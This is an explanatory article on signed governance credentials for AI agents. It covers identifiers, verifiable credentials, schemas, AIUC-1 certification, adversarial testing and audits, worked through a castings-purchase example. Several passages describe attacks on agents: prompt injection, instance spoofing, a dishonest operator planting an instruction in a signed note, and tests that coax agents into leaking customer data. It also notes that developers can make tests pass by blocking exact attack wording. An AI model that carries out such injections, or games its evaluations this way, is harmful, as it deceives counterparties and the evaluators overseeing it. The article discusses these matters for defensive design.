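# Governance credentials for AI agents and the trust networks built on them

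## What a governance credential is and the problem it addresses

A governance credential is a signed, portable statement of which person or organisation operates an AI agent and is accountable for it, what the agent may do, what tests it has passed and who oversees its work. An AI agent is a software system, built around a machine-learning model, that plans and carries out actions such as writing to strangers, running other programs or buying goods. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers, standards bodies and companies proposed that agents show one another these credentials before interacting and use them to decide how far to cooperate.

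Governance credentials are needed when AI agents from different firms deal with each other and no employee is watching. Suppose a pump manufacturer has an AI purchasing agent that can request quotes, send out technical drawings and pay deposits. A sales agent it has never dealt with offers it €80,000 worth of valve castings at well below the usual price. The sales agent asks for the drawings to confirm the quote and a €24,000 deposit to start production. A third firm's freight agent will arrange delivery and needs the factory's address, its receiving hours and the value of the load. The manufacturer has no contract or shared login system with either firm.

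Before it releases the drawings or the money, the purchasing agent needs to establish whether a real castings firm is responsible for the offer, and which one, so that the manufacturer has somebody to pursue if nothing arrives. It also needs to establish whether that firm has allowed its agent to agree to this price and, because the drawings are trade secrets, whether anyone has checked that the sales agent keeps one customer's files out of its conversations with others. The same questions apply to the freight agent, with which the purchasing agent has exchanged no messages. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, says in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that when an agent starts a transaction, nobody has a reliable way to confirm "who or what is really on the other end".

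### Agents, keys and signatures

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as the underlying model plus whatever gives it basic functions, such as its memory and the code that passes it inputs and executes its commands. An agent instance is that agent running for one particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. A statement that is true of the agent as a firm set it up can be false of a particular instance. For example, the castings firm may run five hundred instances of its sales agent on one model, and the instance now asking for drawings may have read a malicious message an hour ago.

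The rest of the vocabulary comes from cryptography. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Someone who has a document's hash can therefore recognise the document later and notice if it has changed.

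Software generates a private key, which is a very large number that the owner keeps secret, and computes a public key from it, which the owner shares with everybody. Computing the private key from the public one is infeasible. To sign a document, the owner's software combines a hash of the document with the private key to produce a digital signature. Anyone can then check the signature against the document and the public key. The check succeeds only if the signature was made from exactly that document with the matching private key, so it fails if someone changes €24,000 to €42,000 on the way.

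A public key is only a number, though, and a fraudster can generate a key pair as easily as a castings firm can. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name. A web browser's secure connection, for example, relies on a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to a particular domain name.

A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name that its owner can create without asking an authority. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) defines a DID as a text string made up of the prefix "did", the name of a method, and an identifier specific to that method, as in `did:example:123456789abcdefghi`. The method is a published set of rules for looking up the string. The lookup returns a DID document, a small file that typically lists a public key. If a stranger claims the DID, the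 other side can send a fresh random number, get it back with a signature, and check the signature against the key in the file. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the Web, announced version 1.0 as an official standard in July 2022 and stressed that the scheme needs no central registry (W3C, 2022). Version 1.1 was at the candidate stage in March 2026. Because anyone can create any number of DIDs, control of one shows that a party currently holds the right key, but not which firm, if any, is behind it.

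### A five-line credential

The same consortium publishes the most widely discussed format for signed statements of this kind, the verifiable credential (VC), and had made most of the version 2.0 specifications Web standards by May 2025. Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Credentials Overview*, describe its three roles with the example of a university degree. The university is the issuer, which makes the statement and signs it. The graduate is the holder, who keeps the credential and shows it. An employer who checks it is the verifier. In the castings deal the issuer could be a testing firm, the holder is the sales agent and the verifier is the purchasing agent. Stripped of formatting, the credential might look like this:

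```
issuer:       did:example:testing-firm
subject:      did:example:sales-agent
claim:        passed customer-data confidentiality test, 14 September 2026
valid until:  14 March 2027
signature:    z3FXQ7...9kVm
```

A real VC uses JSON, a common text format for structured data, and has a few more fields, such as the type of credential and a link to the vocabulary that defines its terms. The holder normally wraps one or more credentials in a presentation, a short-lived message for one verifier.

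Suppose the purchasing agent looks up the testing firm's DID, finds its public key, and the signature passes. The agent can now conclude that whoever holds the firm's private key signed these lines and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the test took place or was any good. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) states that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". The signature also stays the same if the testing firm regrets its verdict in November, so a credential also needs some means of revocation, or withdrawal before its expiry date.

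Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, give a list of conditions that is useful for seeing how much work the signature does. For a party to trust an ID,

1. the ID it receives must be the one that the author created,
2. the claimed author must be the real author,
3. the ID must belong to the instance that shows it, and
4. the party must trust the author.

A valid signature establishes the first two conditions, provided the verifier has the author's genuine public key, but not the third. An attacker can copy the five lines above and attach them to its own agent, which Chan and colleagues call instance spoofing. Asking the agent to prove control of the subject's DID stops an attacker who has copied only the text, but not one who also has the private key. The fourth condition requires a judgement about the testing firm, which cryptography cannot provide. The source of this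 list describes the four conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Much of the confusion about "trusted agents" comes from running together four kinds of information, which usually come from different places.

| Kind of information | Question about the sales agent | Who is placed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which firm runs it and answers for it? | A company register, a bank, a certificate authority |
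| Authorisation | May it agree to this price and take this deposit? | The castings firm |
| Governance status | Who tested it, for what, and does a person review its larger commitments? | An auditor or testing firm; the castings firm, less convincingly |
| Reputation | How have its earlier deals gone? | Earlier customers |

An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence on the others. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) points out that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to allow it, and that a service can confirm an agent's authority for some action without learning who gave it that authority. The second point matters in practice because identifiers exchanged to build trust could, Flanagan worries, let services piece together what a person is doing across many sites. Someone designing a credential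 should therefore ask which of the four questions the verifier needs answered, since it may not need a name.

An agent's identity also doesn't establish its competence. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, a 2026 survey, treats identity as the first prerequisite when agents from different organisations meet, but treats whether an agent's claimed capability is real as a separate question. A well-known, fully identified castings firm can put an untested agent on the market. That agent can have full authority to accept the order and still leak the drawings to another customer who words a request cleverly. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes the general problem that an agent can pass every authentication check and exceed its mandate moments later, for example because of prompt injection, in which text planted in its input overrides its instructions.

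Governance status and reputation are perhaps the easiest pair to confuse, since both bear on how an agent is likely to behave, but an agent can have one without the other. A new sales agent may have passed a demanding test last week and have no customers yet, while an old one may have a spotless record on €500 orders and never have been tested. A governance credential can carry identity, authorisation and governance status together, or a holder can collect a separate credential for each from whichever issuer has the relevant information. Reputation needs a different system because it comes from many reporters, some of whom may lie, and it changes with every deal.

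### Where the idea came from

The proposal in this form goes back to *IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, which describes several problems caused by missing information. A user may be unable to verify a system's safety certification, an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and someone trying to shut down a malfunctioning system may not know whom to contact. Other fields solved similar problems by giving individual things identifiers. An aircraft's tail number, for instance, leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. The proposed AI ID contains an identifier, which is a unique string referring to an instance, and attributes, which can be almost anything a counterparty would find useful. The paper's examples of attributes include past incidents, test results, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and the other instances that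 created this one.

They recommended limited experiments, mainly where AI systems handle money or contact real people, and thought services should still admit instances without an ID.

In their 2025 paper on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues treat IDs as one part of a larger set of technical systems outside the agent. These systems have three functions: attributing actions and information to agents and people, shaping interactions, and detecting and remedying harm. Credentials belong to attribution, which the paper divides into identity binding, certification and agent IDs.

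Identity binding authenticates a legal person, such as a company, and links it to an agent or to the agent's actions. The name can stay private. For example, an intermediary could hold the castings firm's identity and release it only if the deposit disappears. Certification means making, checking and revoking claims about an agent's properties or behaviour, such as which tools it can reach, how it handles sensitive information and how much it may do without a person's approval. The agent ID contains a unique identifier for the instance and links to the identity binding and certifications. A governance credential provides certification, and also identity binding if it names the operator.

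The paper also gives a reason to expect credentials to make agents safer, not just better documented. Agents do harm largely through their dealings with others, so counterparties can limit the damage by turning away agents that lack certain safeguards, which also gives developers a motive to add them. The paper compares this with browsers that flag websites lacking a secure connection. The plan is fragile because IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, and a purchasing agent that refuses every uncertified supplier in the first year may find nobody to buy from. The certificates must also be meaningful, and the paper warns that certification can give a false sense of security.

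### Why website certificates and login tokens fall short

The castings firm presumably has a website with a valid certificate, which would assure the purchasing agent of a secure connection to whoever controls the domain. But hundreds of agent instances can operate behind one domain, and an ordinary website certificate contains no information about their permissions, tests or oversight. It also secures only one connection at a time. Otsuka and colleagues point out that when a request travels through several intermediaries, nothing beyond the first point where the encrypted connection ends can see the original caller. If the sales agent relays the freight agent's request for the factory's address, the purchasing agent sees only a connection to the sales agent.

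Login tokens fail for a different reason. OAuth, the protocol that lets a person give an app access to an account without sharing the password, issues a token that works at a particular service. The user must already have an account there and be present to approve the access. The purchasing agent has no account with the castings firm, and no one is present to approve. Chan and colleagues add that an OAuth token cannot link an agent's activity across different counterparties, or tie sub-agents to the agent that created them. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth works well when one client acts at one service, but poorly when agents pass a task along a chain. They also find that a service in another firm typically has no prior reason to trust the token's issuer, and no shared vocabulary for the permissions in the token.

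Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations use shared API keys, which are password-like strings that give access to a program, for their agents, and that only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. If the castings firm's agents share a key, no one can tell from the key which of them took the order.

A closer fit is the Agent Card of A2A (Agent2Agent), Google's protocol for messages between agents. The card is a file that lists an agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. The publisher writes the card and can also sign it. A signature on the castings firm's card shows that the holder of a certain key published it, but no outside party has vouched for its contents. The five-line credential above improves on the card only because somebody other than the castings firm signed it.

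Not everyone thinks agents need new mechanisms. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) treat agents as one more kind of software workload and build on existing standards. In the March version, posted by the IETF (2026), the main standards body for Internet protocols, they complain that many projects reinvent existing mechanisms and risk incompatible results. Reusing standards seems right for identity and authorisation, which have decades of work to draw on, but is less convincing for governance status. Otsuka and colleagues found that work on governance still consists largely of documents that identify problems or set directions, with little that an engineer could implement.

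By late 2026 there were more than a dozen competing proposals for agent identity and authorisation. *AIP* (2026) lists four IETF drafts from the first months of the year alone, and *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) adds others, including schemes from AWS, Microsoft and Google. An IETF working group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues by September, but there is no common standard, and *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) finds no clear winner. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, the most downloaded identity scheme in that comparison, identifies the agent making a request but not whom the agent acts for or what it may do.

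## Deciding what the credential should say

Many facts about the sales agent would be useful to the purchasing agent in the castings deal, but nobody could honestly certify some of them. Chan and colleagues propose, as a minimum, that a certificate claim only what somebody can realistically find out about the agent with current science. They doubt, for example, that anyone could give a useful bound on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. It therefore helps to sort the possible claims by how somebody could find out whether they are true.

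| Kind of claim | Example for the sales agent | Who is placed to make it | How long it stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact of record | The castings firm operates it; an insurer covers leaks up to €250,000 | A company register; the insurer | Until the record changes or the policy lapses |
| Configuration | Release 4.2, with these tools; a manager approves orders above €50,000 | The operator, or the company that hosts the agent | Until the next update, which may be hours away |
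| Test result | Disclosed another customer's drawings in 2 of 400 attempts on 14 September 2026 | Whoever ran the test | For good, but it loses relevance when the agent changes |
| Conformity | Meets a named edition of a named standard | A qualified auditor | Until the agent or the standard changes |
| Prediction | Will keep the drawings confidential | Nobody, as a statement of fact | Unknown |

The operator knows the agent's configuration best but also has the most reason to slant the description of it. Parts of the configuration also go out of date at different rates. In the classification of Otsuka and colleagues, a trained model keeps its identity until somebody retrains it, a configured agent keeps its identity for a session or a task, and a running process keeps its identity for even less time. A single expiry date would be wrong for most of these. An issuer could vouch for the model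 version for six months, but the operator might connect a new tool the same afternoon.

A test result has the opposite problem, since it remains true after it stops being useful. Chan and colleagues want capability claims to account for changes made to a model after its original training. They expect this to require analysing the agent's logs, which nobody yet knows how to do without exposing private data. They also point out that a high capability score may count against an agent. If strong agents are good at passing malicious instructions to weaker ones undetected, a cautious user might want to deal only with agents no stronger than their own.

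Predictions fail the rule because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so verifying what an agent is doesn't guarantee what it will do. But an operator can often replace a prediction with something knowable. "Will keep the drawings confidential" could become a test result, or an insurer's signed commitment to pay up to €250,000 if the drawings leak. The insurer's commitment is probably more credible than the operator's assurance, because an insurer that signs too freely loses money.

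### Three schemas compared

A schema fixes which fields a credential has and what may go in them. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari et al., 2025) describes AgentFacts, a signed file about an agent. AgentFacts is part of NANDA, a proposed directory for agents across the Internet. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) gives each agent a decentralized identifier (DID) and a set of verifiable credentials (VCs) covering its origin, capabilities and compliance.

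The third entry outlines a schema. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides an agent's claims into three kinds: static attributes such as the model version, dynamic context such as the current task, and delegation information, meaning whom the agent acts for and within what limits. *Agent Credentials*, a proposal for further work in the coalition, expands these into a longer list of credential types.

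| Subject | AgentFacts | AgentDID | CoSAI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Provider's name, web address and optional DID; jurisdiction | Origin of the agent | Ownership |
| Model and software | Version number of the agent | Base model, sources of training data | Software, configuration |
| Tools and abilities | Skills, with input and output formats | Tools and supported functions | Capabilities, tools, skills |
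| Test results | Performance score, uptime, date of last audit | Benchmark, version, scores, link to report | Malware scan, risk or trust score |
| Conformity | A level, such as "verified" | Regulatory compliance, audit records | Compliance with named policies |
| Dates | Issue and expiry | None in the printed example | Refresh intervals still open |

The full AgentFacts example describes a Salesforce translation agent, and much of it concerns quality of service. It states that 95% of responses arrive within 280 milliseconds and that the agent was available 99.93% of the time over 90 days. These facts can be known, and a buyer of translations would want them. The governance fields are much weaker. The performance score is 4.8, with no scale and no named test. Salesforce is both the provider and the issuer of the certification, so "verified" here means that the company vouches for its own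 agent. The certification dates from 15 March 2025 and the last audit from 1 April, so the certification cannot be based on that audit. The example is only an illustration, and Raskar and colleagues do provide for outside auditors, but implementers tend to copy illustrations.

AgentDID's sample credential is better on test results. It records a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a benchmark for language-model agents, along with the benchmark's version and a link to the full report. The score is the unweighted average of four part-scores, which the credential also lists: 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for using tools in a web shop, 0.68 for working with an operating system and 0.89 for lateral thinking. The printed example has no test date or expiry, although Xu and colleagues have verifiers check that a credential is still within its validity period. The scores measure only competence, so an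 agent that does well in the web shop may still disclose another customer's drawings.

The CoSAI list is the broadest, but some of its items seem poorly suited to a signed credential. One is "intent", which is close to a prediction. An issuer can record the task an agent was given, but not what the agent will try to do. An issuer can know the dynamic context, but it can change within seconds, so a credential valid for months can't keep it current. Xu and colleagues leave such matters out of their credentials and have the verifier check them with a small task when the agents meet.

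None of the three has a field for when a person must approve the agent's actions, which seems a serious gap for an agent that takes deposits. Chan and colleagues suggest including a claim about the agent's authorised level of autonomy, but they caution that regular human oversight does not necessarily make an agent more trustworthy.

### One grade or a list of claims

A verifier with a thousand suppliers may not want to read a dozen fields for each. Marques, in *Portable Trust for AI Agents*, presents a commercial answer from the vendor asqav, called Governance Attestation. Each agent gets a signed file with one of four levels:

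- L0, Unknown: the agent has no signed activity in the last 30 days.
- L1, Monitored: it has at least one signed action in that time.
- L2, Governed: it meets L1, and its owner has at least one enabled policy.
- L3, Autonomous: it meets L2, and nobody has revoked or suspended it in the last 90 days.

The file expires after seven days. Marques argues that when every layer of software adds its own score, two systems can receive the same valid, signed information and still reach different decisions. One public rule has a real advantage over a secret score because an auditor can recompute the level from the signed records, and anyone who dislikes the result has to argue about the rule.

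But these particular rules measure very little. An organisation with one trivial policy satisfies the policy condition for L2. As published, the rules would also let an agent that started work yesterday reach L3 today, since it has signed an action and has not yet been suspended. The level does not show whether the sales agent leaks drawings. Two buyers who see the same level may also decide differently, because one may insist on L3 while the other accepts L2.

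Verifiers agree because they apply the same public rule, and a public rule works just as well on itemised claims. The purchasing agent could require "an outside confidentiality test of the current release within six months, and insurance of at least €100,000", and any other verifier applying that rule to the same credentials would get the same answer. A freight company that never sees a drawing could apply a different rule to the same claims. A single grade would not give either of them the information it needs.

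The better argument for a grade is that it discloses less. A list of the sales agent's model and tools is useful to an attacker, and the castings firm may regard parts of it as trade secrets. *Agent Credentials* lists selective disclosure, in which the holder reveals only some of the claims, as a feature to define. That would remove much of the objection to using individual claims. A reasonable design is to sign each claim and publish a rule for computing a grade from them, so that a verifier can use the grade or ignore it.

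asqav's file goes a short way towards this. Next to the level it has hashes of the agent's capability manifest (the list of its model, tools and permissions) and of its policy. These are no help to a verifier that has not seen the documents themselves. The sample file also lists "soc2_audit", a reference to a common type of security audit, without an auditor or a date.

### Fixed fields or free text

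The VC standard makes a credential portable but doesn't specify how to write the claims inside it. One castings firm might write `approval_limit: 50000` and another `human_review: true`, and software written for one could not interpret the other. *Agent Credentials* says this creates custom integration work for every issuer and verifier, and proposes shared schemas for selected uses. It acknowledges that some definitions may be "opinionated". Somebody has to decide, for instance, whether a manager who approves orders in batches counts as human review.

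Language models allow a credential to state its rules in ordinary sentences instead. The castings firm could write that a sales manager approves orders above €50,000, except repeat orders from customers of at least two years, and that nobody is on duty between Christmas and New Year. No committee would have thought to include a field for the holiday, but the purchasing agent's model could easily read the sentence.

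Deciding on that basis has two problems. If the same model can give different outputs for the same input, the purchasing agent might accept a signed sentence on Monday and reject it on Tuesday, and nobody could reconstruct why. The text is also input from a stranger. A dishonest operator could add an instruction to release the drawings, and the signature would still be valid because the operator signed it.

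AgentFacts partly remedies the rigidity of fixed fields. The file links to a vocabulary that defines its terms, so designers can add fields later without breaking older software. Free text seems safe enough for information that the fields still don't cover, if it can only make the verifier stricter. The purchasing agent would release drawings or money based on fixed fields alone, but it could refuse or ask an employee because of what its model read in the note. Someone who planted instructions in the note would then gain very little.

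### What Singapore and NIST ask for

Singapore has published relevant work but has not settled which fields a credential should contain. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a Model Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, which Otsuka and colleagues list as having four governance dimensions. They also list an October 2025 addendum from the country's Cyber Security Agency that covers identity spoofing and authentication controls, both of which a credential would have to address.

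In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still gathering views. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from February, asks what metadata is essential to an agent's identity, whether it should be fixed or vary with the task, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. The proposed project is about agents inside an enterprise, and its first phase excludes "external agents from untrusted sources", which is the situation in the castings deal. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separately asked for information on securing agents and, according to Otsuka and colleagues, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February.

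*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post that draws on those comments, states more firmly that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It also recommends short-lived credentials for short-lived agents. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), followed in October. In mid-November, the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI), still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". It offered a summary of earlier comments and accepted feedback on a rolling basis. Anyone issuing credentials now has to choose the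 fields without a finished NIST guide.

### Writing the sales agent's credential

For the castings deal, the testing firm and the castings firm should each sign what they know. The five-line credential for the sales agent had a claim that it "passed" a confidentiality test. A fuller version might look like this, with the signatures left out:

```
issuer:       did:example:testing-firm
subject:      did:example:sales-agent
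version:      release 4.2, manifest hash sha256:7d1e...
test:         customer-data confidentiality, test version 2.1
scope:        text conversations in English and German; no attached files
result:       2 disclosures in 400 attempts (pass mark: 4 or fewer)
test date:    14 September 2026
valid until:  14 March 2027, for release 4.2 only

issuer:       did:example:castings-firm
subject:      did:example:sales-agent
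may agree to: orders up to €100,000, deposits up to 30%
approval:     a sales manager approves each order above €50,000
valid until:  31 December 2026
```

The purchasing agent can act on almost every line. The €24,000 deposit is exactly 30% of the €80,000 price, so it falls within the sales agent's authority. The order is above €50,000, so the purchasing agent should ask for evidence that a manager approved it. Technical drawings are normally sent as attached files, which the test did not cover, so the pass is less reassuring than it looked in the five-line version. The purchasing agent might send a dimensioned sketch in text first, or ask for a wider test.

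Now suppose the castings firm writes a single credential itself:

```
issuer:       did:example:castings-firm
subject:      did:example:sales-agent
level:        verified
claim:        independently tested, secure and compliant; human in the loop
```

The signature on this credential would check out just as well, and every phrase in it could be defensible. "Independently tested" is accurate if an outside tester examined release 3 two years ago, on a different model, and recorded 60 disclosures. The test may have measured uptime. "Compliant" could mean compliant with an accounting standard. "Human in the loop" covers a manager who approves two hundred orders with one click, and NIST's August post warns that people who receive too many approval requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. The credential has no expiry date, so the firm never has to revisit any of these claims.

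Operators with something to hide have the most to gain from wording like this. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which sold privacy certification to websites. It claimed to verify their privacy policies but often made no checks. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that websites with its certification were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

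## Testing and auditing an agent before issuing the credential

The testing firm in the castings deal attacked the sales agent 400 times before signing a result. The closest equivalent for real agents is AIUC-1, a set of requirements that leads to a certificate. Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, describes it in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) as the only published standard for agents with both independent certification and adversarial tests, which are deliberate attempts to make an agent misbehave.

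The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes the standard. The startup launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that AIUC planned to offer standards, audits and liability insurance together. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, had been an early employee of the AI company Anthropic.

### How an agent gets the certificate

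AIUC-1 had 51 requirements in July 2026, when Lovable, whose AI agent writes software, announced its certificate (Lovable, 2026). The requirements fall into six domains. The middle column below follows *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC approved. The right-hand column applies each domain to the castings deal.

| Domain | What AIUC-1 covers | A question about the sales agent |
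|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Customer-data policies, access controls, protection against leaks | Does it show one customer's drawings to another? |
| Security | Prompt injection, monitoring, attempts to talk the agent out of its rules | Can a sentence hidden in a drawing change the price? |
| Safety | Harmful outputs, human review of flagged ones | Does it threaten a buyer who wants to cancel? |
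| Reliability | Invented facts, tool calls without permission | Does it promise a delivery date that nobody has set? |
| Accountability | Named owners, approval processes, plans for failures | Who approves an order above €50,000? |
| Society | Cyberattacks, misuse, threats to national security | Would it help a stranger break into a buyer's systems? |

The company first chooses which agent to submit. According to Schellman, the process then usually takes four to eight weeks:

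1. AIUC's staff compare the company's policies, documentation and technical safeguards with the requirements.
2. They help the company fix whatever is missing.
3. AIUC attacks the agent, looking for leaks, invented facts, unsafe tool calls and the like.
4. An accredited auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* explains that the auditor sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Sensiba is an American accounting firm that gained full accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor in November 2026. When it announced its earlier, provisional accreditation, Sensiba wrote that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, so well-written policies alone shouldn't be enough. It also named five other auditing firms, including BDO and Grant Thornton.

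A certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the attacks every quarter. Mindgard reports that AIUC has published no procedure for an agent that fails a retest, so it is unclear when such an agent would lose its certificate.

AIUC also updates the requirements every quarter, so a credential based on AIUC-1 should name the edition. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added many for voice agents. Coding agents need different checks too. Lovable and AIUC's *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026) points out that a chatbot produces text for a person to read, while a coding agent produces programs and database designs that run directly on a company's systems. Lovable's certification therefore covered how its agent handles passwords and keys, whether the code it writes is secure by default, and whether that code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment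 where mistakes do little damage.

The credential should name exactly what the auditor examined. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. Zeltser also warns that a company can meet some requirements in the safety and society domains with documents alone.

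A certificate's scope is harder to see when an agent runs on another company's platform. ElevenLabs, which holds an AIUC-1 certificate, says its platform runs more than three million voice agents for other companies. It also says that building on the platform takes an agent up to 75% of the way to certification, and that the customer has to do the rest. A voice agent advertised as running on an "AIUC-1 certified platform" may therefore never have been tested itself.

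### How many attacks are enough

Kvist told VentureBeat that AIUC tests a customer-support agent, for example, by trying thousands of times to make it say something racist, pay a refund the customer doesn't deserve, or leak another customer's data. ElevenLabs reports 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but its announcement gives neither the number of failures nor the pass mark, so readers can learn little about the agent from the total.

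The castings test, which allowed at most 4 disclosures in 400 attempts, shows why the details matter. Suppose a safe agent discloses a drawing in 0.5% of attempts and an unsafe one in 1.5%. If the attempts are independent, the safe agent passes about 95% of the time and the unsafe one about 28% of the time. Suppose the testing firm instead saves money by making only 40 attempts and allowing one disclosure. The safe agent then passes 98% of the time and the unsafe one 88% of the time. The shorter test hardly distinguishes them, yet an agent that passed either version could claim to have "passed an adversarial confidentiality test".

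It is generous to assume that test attempts are independent, because four hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to one attempt than to four hundred. Mindgard says the usual figure of more than 5,000 AIUC-1 scenarios refers to coverage across attack categories, with many variants of the same attack, not 5,000 different techniques. A verifier would learn much more from the number of distinct techniques, the number of attempts with each and the number that succeeded than from the total.

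AIUC helps a company fix its agent before running the attacks, and Sensiba describes further repairs to weaknesses that the attacks reveal. These repairs are good for the agent's users, but a developer can also make an attack fail by blocking its exact wording. A final round of attacks that the developer has never seen would help show whether the repairs were general.

### Insurance that depends on the certificate

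In February 2026 ElevenLabs announced that it was the first company with an AIUC-1-backed insurance policy in force for AI voice agents. The policy depends directly on the certification. ElevenLabs explains that the tests produce the risk profiles insurers need before they will cover mistakes such as giving a customer incorrect information. Kvist expects agents that pass the audit to get better terms, just as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags.

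Lovable's certificate also came with insurance. According to The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s*, customers who use a certified agent are covered through the Lloyd's of London insurance market against the failures the standard is meant to prevent.

The value of such a policy to the pump manufacturer depends on its wording. The manufacturer is the castings firm's customer, but it did not buy the sales agent and may have no right to claim. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, suggests that a company considering an agent should ask who will underwrite it and what they have excluded. A credential that mentions insurance should list the underwriter, the exclusions, the limit and who can claim. The insurer should sign it, because a vendor could keep showing its own statement after the policy lapsed.

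### A certificate for people to read

So far, none of this gives the purchasing agent much it can check. A company that passes receives a certificate, an audit report and a badge. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* suggests displaying the badge in a website footer or in sales material. Anyone can copy the badge, and the report is written for human buyers who have time to read it.

A public registry is somewhat better. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that works on cloud and AI security, announced that companies on its STAR Registry could add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their listings. A purchasing agent could open the registry over a secure connection, find the castings firm, and see an outside organisation's confirmation that the firm has had something certified. The announcement mentions no signed file that identifies the certified agent, its release or its tools, and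 no way to match the listing to the agent asking for drawings.

Lovable now automatically generates a security page for every app that a customer publishes on its platform. The Next Web reports that the page draws the active controls directly from the app, so the builder doesn't have to fill in anything. Such a page can be more current than an annual audit, but Lovable is reporting on apps built with its own product, and the intended reader is still a buyer's security team.

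Turning an AIUC-1 certificate into a verifiable credential would take little new cryptography. AIUC could sign a short file with the agent's identifier, a hash of its capability manifest, the edition of the standard and the date and result of the latest quarterly test. But agents change between tests. If the castings firm updates its sales agent every week, the agent will have gone through about 13 releases by the next retest. AIUC would have to decide which changes are allowed before the agent needs a new credential. Allowing none would make the credential out of date within a week, while allowing all of them would make the hash useless.

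### Auditing a company or a laboratory

Many firms will instead show a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation controls its use of AI. An auditor might ask the castings firm who approves new agents, how the firm assesses risks and what it does after an incident.

A firm can honestly pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit even if its sales agent leaks confidential information. Its procedures may require a confidentiality test for every release, but the auditor may have checked the records for a different agent. Sensiba, which audits against the standard, writes that it does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. The certificate is still useful evidence of how the firm will handle a leak, because a firm with named owners and an incident procedure is more likely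 to respond. It belongs in a credential about the operator, and a verifier shouldn't count it as a test of the agent.

ISO/IEC 42001 divides the work better than AIUC-1, where the company that writes the standard also accredits the auditors. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standards bodies write the requirements, certification firms audit companies against them, and accreditation boards check the certification firms. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from the Indian accreditation board NABCB, has a certification firm show, clause by clause, which of its documents meets each requirement for bodies that certify AI management systems.

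The audits planned under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, are broader still. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set.

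Such an audit could find serious problems in how a laboratory builds and guards its models. But an auditor at the laboratory would not see the instructions, tools and approval limits that the castings firm chose after it licensed a model. Neither this audit nor an ISO/IEC 42001 audit certifies a particular agent.

### Who pays the issuer

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps applicants prepare, runs test attacks on their agents and issues the certificates. It also sells insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings, where bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them. This gives the agencies a reason to be lenient, and Zeltser notes that it contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial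 crisis.

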